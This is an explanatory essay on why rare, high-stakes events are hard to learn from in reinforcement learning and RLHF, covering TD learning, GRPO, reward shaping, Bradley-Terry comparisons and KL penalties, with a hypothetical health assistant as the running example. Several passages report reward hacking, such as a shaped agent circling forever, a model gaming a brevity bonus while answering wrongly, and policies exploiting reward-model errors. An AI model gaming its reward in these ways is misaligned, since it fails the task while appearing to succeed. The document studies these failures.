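Some rare events are much easier to estimate than 1/√(np) implies, even when their probability stays the same. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proved that a form of TD learning can need far less data than direct averaging, because many rare events come at the end of a series of fairly ordinary steps.

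Suppose a failure requires four mishaps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of failure is then 1 in 10,000, and estimating it to within 20% by counting failures takes about 250,000 complete runs. But a learner can also estimate the four probabilities separately and multiply them. Estimating each one to within 10% is enough, because independent errors partly cancel, and that takes 900 observations per mishap, or 3,600 in total. The gap widens quickly with the number of mishaps:

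| Mishaps in a row | Probability of failure | Complete runs for direct averaging | Single-step observations for the linked estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 900 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 25 million | 8,100 |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 25 billion | 18,000 |

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of mishaps for the direct method, but with the square of that number for the linked method. TD learning uses the same idea in environments where an agent can move back and forth between states. The value of each state depends on the values of its neighbours, so accurate information about short steps can be combined into an accurate estimate of a distant event. Cheng and Weare studied least-squares TD, which collects many short sequences, uses them to estimate how often each state leads to every other state, and solves the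 resulting equations for all the values at once.

They proved that the data required for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, even when direct averaging needs exponentially more. In their experiments, an agent moved only between neighbouring states on a line of 20, 40 or 80 states, and tended to stay near the middle or either end. The error of the TD estimates grew more slowly than the cube of the number of states, while that of direct averaging grew exponentially.

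The proof requires the data to include enough sequences that start from every state, including the unlikely ones. In the example with four mishaps, the learner needs 900 observations that start after the third mishap. If every run starts from normal conditions, only 1 run in 1,000 gets that far. Multiplying the four observed fractions then gives the same number as counting failures directly, so the advantage disappears. Cheng and Weare found the same effect when they drew starting states according to how often the agent would naturally visit them. The errors grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually gave no answer, even with about five million samples.

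A chain of reasonably likely steps must also connect the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. A car that gradually drifts out of its lane may meet these conditions, but a cable that breaks without warning doesn't, because there are no intermediate states to learn from. This helps explain why plain TD learning did badly in Frank and colleagues' experiments, where rare events came as sudden jumps. They also used a version of TD learning that updates after every step, and Cheng and Weare expect such versions to converge very slowly when the event is rare.

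The theorem covers only systems with a finite list of states and a separate value for each, not the neural networks behind modern AI systems. The limit also grows with the cube of the number of states, so it is less reassuring when there are many. A patient described by 20 yes-or-no facts can be in about a million states, and the cube of a million is 10^18. A useful estimate would have to treat similar patients alike, and it could be wrong if two patients who look similar face very different risks.

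Cheng and Weare also take the reward as given. Linking states could help a health assistant estimate how likely a conversation is to end in an untreated heart attack, but people would still have to supply the figure of 50,000 units.

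## Why is trial-and-error training slow when reward is rare or late?

Besides estimating the value of a policy, the learner has to find a better one, which adds two difficulties. The first is exploration, or coming across the reward at all. The second is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to the reward.

### The combination lock

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between left and right, and receives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, about once in 1.05 million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded. Every failure gives the same reward of zero, whether 2 choices were right or 19, so the agent cannot tell whether it is getting closer. If it were told after each choice whether that choice was correct, it would know the whole sequence after one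 episode.

The lock is purely an exploration problem, because a single success reveals all 20 correct choices. Credit assignment becomes a problem when 20 decisions each add to a total score and the agent receives only that total. Suppose each contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the agent must estimate how much better one option is than the other at a single decision, with a typical error of 0.25 units. This takes 64 episodes if each decision has its own score, but 1,280 if the agent receives only the total, because the other 19 decisions add noise.

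In many real tasks, reward is both rare and late. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 14 billion parameters on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test, and because the reward came at the end, it was unclear which of about ten commands had mattered. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 of training and 0.181 at step 146.

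### When every attempt fails

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction that seems to increase reward:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
2. A checker scores each attempt, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.
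4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For K = 16, that is 81% when p is 1 in 10 and 1.6% when p is 1 in 1,000.

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. When the model was rewarded only for complete success, the share of mazes it solved rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths that don't cross, its success rate started at 2.4% and stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%. Zhu and colleagues think the model succeeded too rarely to learn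 from its successes. This explanation is probably incomplete, because if every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups of 16 attempts would contain one. The successes may have been concentrated in a few easy puzzles.

Partial credit, for example for keeping the dots in place and filling the grid, raised the model's score on FlowFree to 7.9%. On mazes, the model reached 72.2% with partial credit, no better than with the simpler reward. Partial credit seems to matter mainly when complete success is rare.

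Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a useful behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it. They trained small language models on a text game in which a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, switching tools is the better bet. They varied how often the models' original training data showed a player switching at that point, then applied reinforcement learning.

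When the data showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 training runs learned it, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. Training even reduced the models' small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

The results were also nearly all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch over the whole run. A run with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the behaviour, rising to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. More training made rarer switches learnable. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The models had at most 85 million parameters,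 and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of 35 is specific to their game and training method.

The same threshold gives a rough estimate of how much training data the health assistant would need. Suppose it recognises a heart attack in 10% of critical conversations. A group of 16 answers then has an 81% chance of containing a correct one, so 35 successful groups would take about 43 critical conversations. If these come up once in 10,000 conversations, the developer has to train on about 430,000 conversations and 6.9 million answers. A developer who can write critical conversations on purpose needs only 43 conversations and 688 answers. Both estimates assume that a checker can recognise the right answer.

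### Finding the first success

*Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025) describes several older remedies for poor exploration, which make the agent try more varied things. Some reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states or states where its predictions are poor. Another, hindsight experience replay, treats a place the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal, so the agent still learns from a failed attempt how to get there.

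In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. A bonus for variety, which rewarded less predictable wording, made the model's output increasingly random but made hardly any more problems solvable. Adding easier problems didn't help either. The model improved on problems where it already earned rewards, but its progress on the hard ones stalled.

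Giving the model a hint did help. Qu and colleagues gave it the opening of a human-written solution to finish, while also training it on the same problems without the hint. The model began to earn rewards on the hinted versions, and some of what it learned carried over to the unhinted ones, so it solved 10% more of the hard problems. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 48% to 58%. The method only works if somebody already knows how a good solution starts. Doctors often have this knowledge about medical emergencies, even if an AI system seldom encounters them.

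### Rare events that happen anyway

The health assistant doesn't have to search for emergencies, because some users will have heart attacks whatever it does. Ecoffet and André distinguish such rare events, which eventually occur, from sparse rewards that depend on the agent's behaviour and may never occur. In their 2021 partner-choice experiment, some training methods were still much less effective when events were rare.

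The agent chose how much effort to offer and which partners to accept, and could earn a reward of at most 50. When every partner was open to cooperation, two policy gradient methods and an evolution strategy all scored between 45 and 48. When only one partner in ten was open to cooperation, the evolution strategy still scored 46.2, but the policy gradient methods scored 35.7 and 24.9. The policy gradient methods updated the policy from batches of 4,000 steps, and most of those steps now had a reward of zero whatever the agent did. The evolution strategy ran 14 variants of the policy for a whole episode each and moved towards the best. It ranked the variants by total reward, so steps without a reward didn't affect the ranking.

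This advantage is smaller than it sounds. Episodes could last ten times as long when willing partners were ten times as rare, so each episode offered as many opportunities as before. The evolution strategy could learn from opportunities that were spread out, but reaching them still took longer. It also adjusted only 34 numbers, while a large language model has billions.

### Which step earned the reward?

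Delayed rewards make credit assignment harder because more happens between an action and its reward. In TD learning, information about a reward also moves back only one step at a time. The first success raises the value of the state just before the reward, and a later visit to that state raises the value of the state before that.

A delay of years also limits the number of rounds of trying, measuring and adjusting, and more data cannot remove that limit. A clinic that waits ten years to measure kidney function can complete only three rounds in 30 years, however many patients it has.

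Much recent work on AI agents that take many steps tries to divide the final reward among those steps. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model writes summaries of its work that cite the turns it identifies as critical. Training then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and gives the important ones more weight. *AttnSR* (2026) instead traces which steps contributed to the final answer using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. On ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, this improved results with 29.9% fewer interactions.

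Credit for single steps can be misleading, because the outcome also depends on what happens afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a step's estimated credit by the share of the variation in outcomes caused by the choice at that step. If the choice accounts for a twentieth of the variation and later luck for the rest, the step keeps only a twentieth of its estimated credit. This improved results on three sets of simulated tasks.

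*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, reports that nearly all work on training models to score individual steps aims to do so without people labelling each one. It also reports that smaller models benefit from rewards that come in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler dense rewards.

Methods that divide a final reward among earlier steps can't work until that reward arrives. They make better use of successes, but they don't help a model that always fails or a clinic that must wait ten years for results.

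### Adding rewards along the way

Another approach, reward shaping, adds extra rewards for signs of progress, but the agent may learn to collect these and neglect the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, and never reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw similar behaviour in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for heading towards its goal and no penalty for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

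Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, which has no discounting (γ = 1), the potential rises by 3 with each move forward. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

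The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as the episode gets longer. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the first term remains, and shaping can change the best policy unless the potential is the same wherever the agent stops.

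Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. For example, rewarding a health assistant for every question it asks about symptoms could teach it to keep asking questions. Rewarding it for an early measurement, such as lower blood pressure, carries a similar risk.

Recent language models have the same problem. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that received a large bonus for short reasoning before it had learned to solve any problems. It gave an answer in the required format 99.3% of the time, but 1,270 of its 1,319 answers were wrong. Another reward was meant to stop a model from copying the answer into its reasoning. That model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guessed.

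Potential-based shaping is safe, but it helps only as much as the designer's knowledge allows. The ideal potential is the true value function, which is what the learner is trying to find. For the combination lock, counting the correct choices so far would work perfectly, but the designer would have to know the combination. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the learner's initial value estimates. These estimates can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good they are, but they don't change what the reward favours. If the original reward leaves out rare emergencies, the shaped reward will too.

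The theorem also doesn't cover RLHF in general. As Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it applies to rewards added to the original reward, whereas a reward model replaces the original.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model scores every answer, so the learner no longer gets long runs of zeros. But the scores also have to differ enough to learn from. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose it gives three likely answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The ranking may be perfect, but the advantages are only −0.01, 0 and 0.01, so each update barely changes the policy.

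Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the language model is likely to give. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. This comparison assumes that reward models use the same overall scale, since multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase the variance. Even on the same scale, a reward model can have a low variance if it uses most of the scale to separate answers that the language model almost never gives.

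In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human judgement. Five imperfect reward models ranked 59 to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. Early in training, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the language model eventually exploits an inaccurate reward model's mistakes and the true reward can fall. Results also depend on the language model being trained, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's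 answers but similar scores to another's.

This is a problem when stakes vary as widely as they do for the health assistant. If its rewards must fit between −1 and 1, and the worst error loses 50,000 units, then an ordinary difference of 1 unit shrinks to about 0.00004, and ordinary answers would improve very slowly. Some versions of GRPO avoid this by dividing the advantages in each group by the spread of the group's scores. But then a conversation with 1 unit at stake changes the model about as much as one with 50,000. Critical conversations would provide roughly a ten-thousandth of the training signal, although they account for five-sixths of what is at stake.

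## Do human comparisons of AI answers capture rare, high-stakes differences?

Rescaling rewards helps only if they already reflect the true stakes. Human comparisons record which answer a person prefers but usually not by how much, so a reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one answer over another. This works fairly well for everyday differences in quality, but it provides very little information about rare, high-stakes cases.

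### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that every answer has a hidden strength. The probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is e^r, where r is the answer's reward, then

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

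This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. (Other models of preference, such as those based on regret, make different assumptions about what people compare.)

Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons as follows:

1. The reward model scores both answers in a labelled pair.
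2. The formula converts the difference in scores into the probability, P, of the choice that the person actually made.
3. The loss for the pair is −ln P, which is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the choice and large if it confidently predicted the opposite.
4. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, with a force proportional to 1 − P.

The last step gives a pair less influence once the reward model predicts it well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as concentrating on hard examples. The force is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.007 when the preferred answer is already 5 points ahead.

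### Too few critical comparisons

The first weakness is that comparison sets contain few critical conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is critical, a set of 100,000 comparisons contains about ten critical ones. A reward model that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A developer would not notice, because even a test on 100,000 fresh comparisons has a typical error of 0.14 points when accuracy is about 75%. The ten critical pairs are also outnumbered by 99,990 others in training, although training pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. At the same rate, a set with one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' rankings would contain about three critical cases.

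OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 1 in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

### Large stakes and very large ones

The second weakness is saturation. Once nearly everyone prefers the same answer, raising the stakes further hardly changes their choices. The table shows the Bradley-Terry model's predictions for different reward gaps. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many unanimous labels are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the gap is larger than the one in that row.

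| Difference in reward | Agreement | One dissenting label in | Unanimous labels to rule out a gap this small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 149 | 450 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 66,000 |

Telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 5 therefore takes about 450 labels, and telling it from a gap of 8 takes about 9,000. All the labels must concern the same pair of answers, or pairs with the same gap. Each one-point increase in the smaller gap multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7. If an everyday difference of 1 unit corresponds to 1 point of reward, the health assistant's critical error corresponds to 50,000 points, and the model predicts one dissenting label in every N, where N has more than 21,000 digits.

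In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce this growth. Some training methods compare the latest model's answers with those of a much weaker one. The latest model nearly always wins, so the labels give little information about which of its answers is best. Their method periodically replaces the weaker model with an improved one. They prove that the number of labels needed then grows as a power of the range of rewards instead of exponentially. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

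Intermediate answers help for the same reason that linking neighbouring states helped with rare events. Measuring a gap of 10 with a typical error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 labels if done directly, but about 950 if done by measuring five gaps of 2 and adding them up. But a gap of 50,000 would need 25,000 such steps, and there probably aren't that many meaningfully different answers between "call an ambulance" and "take an antacid".

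Near-certain preferences also make a reward model's other predictions fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three answers. One model predicts that people choose the first over the third 99.99% of the time and the third over the second 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that they choose the first over the second 99.5% of the time. If a second model learns 98.01% instead of 99.99%, a difference that a handful of labels could easily make, the implied figure falls to 50.1%.

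### Agreement is a poor measure of stakes

People may agree on which answer is better simply because the difference is obvious, so inferring high stakes from strong agreement can be a mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and would also prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same value. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would agree. Raters may also judge an answer before its consequences are known.

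Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the result with two models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B improves the other two answers by 0.2 units each. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A is far better overall. They prove that no training method can always find the best available model from comparisons alone, because different stakes can produce the same comparisons.

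This matters only if the model has to trade one prompt off against another. A language model that could give the best possible answer to every prompt would need only a correct ranking of the answers to each one. But a model has limited capacity, and developers usually limit how far training can change it. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the examples, so training involved trade-offs of some kind.

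Such trade-offs can favour the wrong health assistant even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the learned reward gap is 10 points for the critical error and 1 point for each ordinary improvement. Over 10,000 conversations, the polished assistant gains 9,999 points and loses 10, so its total is far higher than that of the other assistant, which should have won by a wide margin.

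Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. However, the labellers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. The proof that this approach finds the best model assumes enough labels to cover every prompt and answer, so the approach doesn't solve the coverage problem.

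### How training exploits errors in the reward

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning searches for answers that it scores highly, including answers that it scores too highly. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability P(x) of each output x with its original probability Q(x):

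KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if errors give the reward a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet the policy's true value may be no higher than the original model's.

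A policy can raise its average reward by making extremely high rewards slightly more common. Raising the probability of rewards above a threshold t to 10/t adds at least 10 to the average. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and for an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, Pareto | KL cost, exponential |
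|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.37 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00008 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can behave normally 99.999% of the time and exploit an enormous scoring error the rest of the time, with almost no penalty. With the light tail, such rewards are so improbable that making them more common incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues named the failure after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing of value, not necessarily that the result is a disaster.

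Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty can raise true value indefinitely if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit. They examined two fairly small reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A search for high-scoring sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value.

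Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed rewards as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They acknowledge that true value and error could both have heavy tails that cancel out, but they don't expect this in practice. The health assistant would be such a case. If a wrong answer about chest pain is worth −50,000 and the reward model gives it −10, the error is +49,990, but the score looks ordinary, so inspecting the scores alone would not reveal the problem.

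Capping rewards prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can hide real differences in stakes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards were capped. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests instead limiting how much more likely any single action can become.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar penalty in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They used the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does. They trained a small language model on a reward model's scores after raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking but made the tail heavy. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. Under the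 KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, even though the training reward kept rising. Under the Rényi penalty, those scores rose and levelled off.

The same thing happened in a second test, where the tail was heavy because the language model learned to exploit faults in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their guarantee covers only tails that shrink faster than a power law. For the Pareto distribution in the table, the standard Rényi penalty of order 2 would still become negligible at high thresholds. Preventing this would require an order above 3.

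### Averages that hide failures

Many developers now give a model several rewards at once, for example for accuracy, completeness and clear writing. Averaging them allows a very good score on one to make up for a serious failure on another, a problem that Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call constraint neglect. RVPO, or reward-variance policy optimisation, is a variant of GRPO that replaces the average with a soft minimum:

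1. A judge scores each answer in the group on every criterion.
2. For each criterion, the scores are put on a common scale by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results Z₁ to Z_M.
3. The method combines them into one advantage for each answer: A = −(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))/M].

The formula gives roughly the ordinary average when k is close to zero and roughly the lowest score when k is very large. Suppose one answer scores 1, 1 and −2 on three criteria, while another scores 0 on all three. Both average 0, but at k = 2 the uneven answer gets −1.45 while the even one still gets 0. Over 99% of the pressure to improve the uneven answer then falls on the criterion where it scored −2.

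Montero and colleagues trained models on medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with written scoring criteria. The table gives scores averaged over five training runs, at each run's best point and at its end. In the "single score" method, an AI judge rates the whole answer at once.

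| Model size (parameters) | Average of criteria: best, final | Single score: best, final | RVPO: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.242, 0.143 | 0.254, 0.217 |

RVPO's clearest advantage over averaging is that its models deteriorate much less late in training. Its advantage over a single score is less consistent, and at 7 billion parameters the single score had a slightly better final result. In an illustrative run at that size, RVPO improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following.

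RVPO focuses on the criteria with the lowest scores, which may not be the most important ones. It can focus as much on a missing heading as on missing advice to call an ambulance. The training data gave essential criteria more weight than optional ones, but for yes-or-no criteria the rescaling in step 2 cancels those weights. An unreliable judge can also make RVPO focus on the wrong criterion. When Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the labels for one criterion, its influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under a strict minimum. They also chose the values of k using results from the same medical test.

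RVPO has a more basic limit for rare events because it compares answers to the same prompt. It can stop good style from hiding a dangerous omission in an answer, but it doesn't make critical conversations more common or give them more weight than ordinary ones. As with GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a safety criterion that every answer in the group fails.

### Caution where reward models disagree

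Another approach is to limit how much training changes the model where the reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave noticeably different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Their variance-aware method uses the average score as the reward and multiplies the penalty for changing an answer's probability by the variance of its scores. This keeps the policy close to the original model where scores are uncertain, while letting it move freely towards answers with reliable scores.

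The experiment compared 80 policies trained with the method to 80 trained without it for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. For GPT-2 with the ten reward models, the method reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the original from 29% to 5%. The smallest proportional reduction in any combination was from 48% to 41%. Average rewards showed no statistically significant difference in any combination.

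These experiments don't show that the method would protect against rare disasters. In six of the seven combinations, an AI model gave each text a range of scores for its aesthetic value, and the experiments treated the midpoint of that range as the true score. Disagreement among reward models also reveals only some kinds of error. Ten models trained on the same 100,000 comparisons might all miss the danger in an answer about chest pain, and their agreement would then look like certainty. Even when they disagree, staying close to the original model helps only if the original handles emergencies well.

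Caution can also reduce ordinary performance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan expect their method to earn less reward when the estimated rewards are accurate, although their tests found no measurable loss. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that making bad outputs less likely should lower the average return somewhat when training includes a KL penalty and has nearly converged. By then the policy is close to the best one for its reward, so changing it for any other reason will tend to move it further from that best policy.

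How much performance caution sacrifices depends on where it is applied. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies it to the reward model, which is trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on this reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved far from the original model. For the health assistant, avoiding the critical error would justify giving up the whole everyday advantage.

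### Targeted labels, rules and rubrics

A developer who knows which cases are critical can write or select those conversations deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in random comparisons. At $1.30 per label, obtaining 1,000 critical comparisons by random sampling would take about 10 million labels and cost $13 million. Labelling 1,000 deliberately chosen comparisons would cost only $1,300, or $100,000 if doctors labelled them at $100 each.

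There is some evidence that describing good and bad responses in detail helps with rare cases. OpenAI wrote such descriptions for the mental health emergencies that appear in 1 message out of 10,000, and consulted clinicians. In October 2025, it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of the descriptions across challenging mental health conversations in real use. In a separate evaluation of difficult conversations, experts found 39% fewer undesired responses. These figures measure how well ChatGPT followed the descriptions, not how users fared afterwards.

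Ordinary comparisons could easily have missed gains of this kind. In a separate project, OpenAI gave ChatGPT safety summaries to help it recognise risks that emerge gradually. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

Targeted training can still fail in uncommon situations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but its safety training can become less reliable after many messages. Written rules also cover only the dangers somebody thought of, unless the model extends them to cases it hasn't seen.

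Rubrics are lists of written criteria. Unlike simple comparisons, they can show how much each criterion matters, but their writers have to choose the weights. In the medical rubrics that Montero and colleagues used, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0 and an optional one had a weight of 0.3. With a ratio of about 3 to 1, the health assistant's critical error would still count for almost nothing next to 9,999 slightly better answers.

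## Do people's choices or their words show how much they care about rare events?

Whoever writes a medical rubric has to decide how much worse a missed heart attack is than a clumsy sentence. The health assistant example used an invented figure of 50,000 units. A developer could estimate the real figure from the risks people accept in everyday life, or could ask people directly. The two methods often give different answers, and for rare events they tend to differ in a predictable direction.

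### Three kinds of preference

Stated preferences are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences are inferred from their choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, in a theory of demand that relied on prices and purchases instead of assumptions about buyers' feelings. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B. A consistent shopper then won't buy B on another day when A is affordable. Given enough consistent choices, economists can construct a utility function, which scores the options so that the shopper always picks the affordable one with the highest score. Inverse reinforcement learning builds a reward function in much the same way.

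A considered preference is what a person would choose with adequate information, options and self-control. Nobody can observe it directly. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar concept, "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests, and notes that economists usually assume choices reveal them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they were rational and informed. These concepts overlap but differ, since a well-informed person with plenty of self-control may still choose something bad for them.

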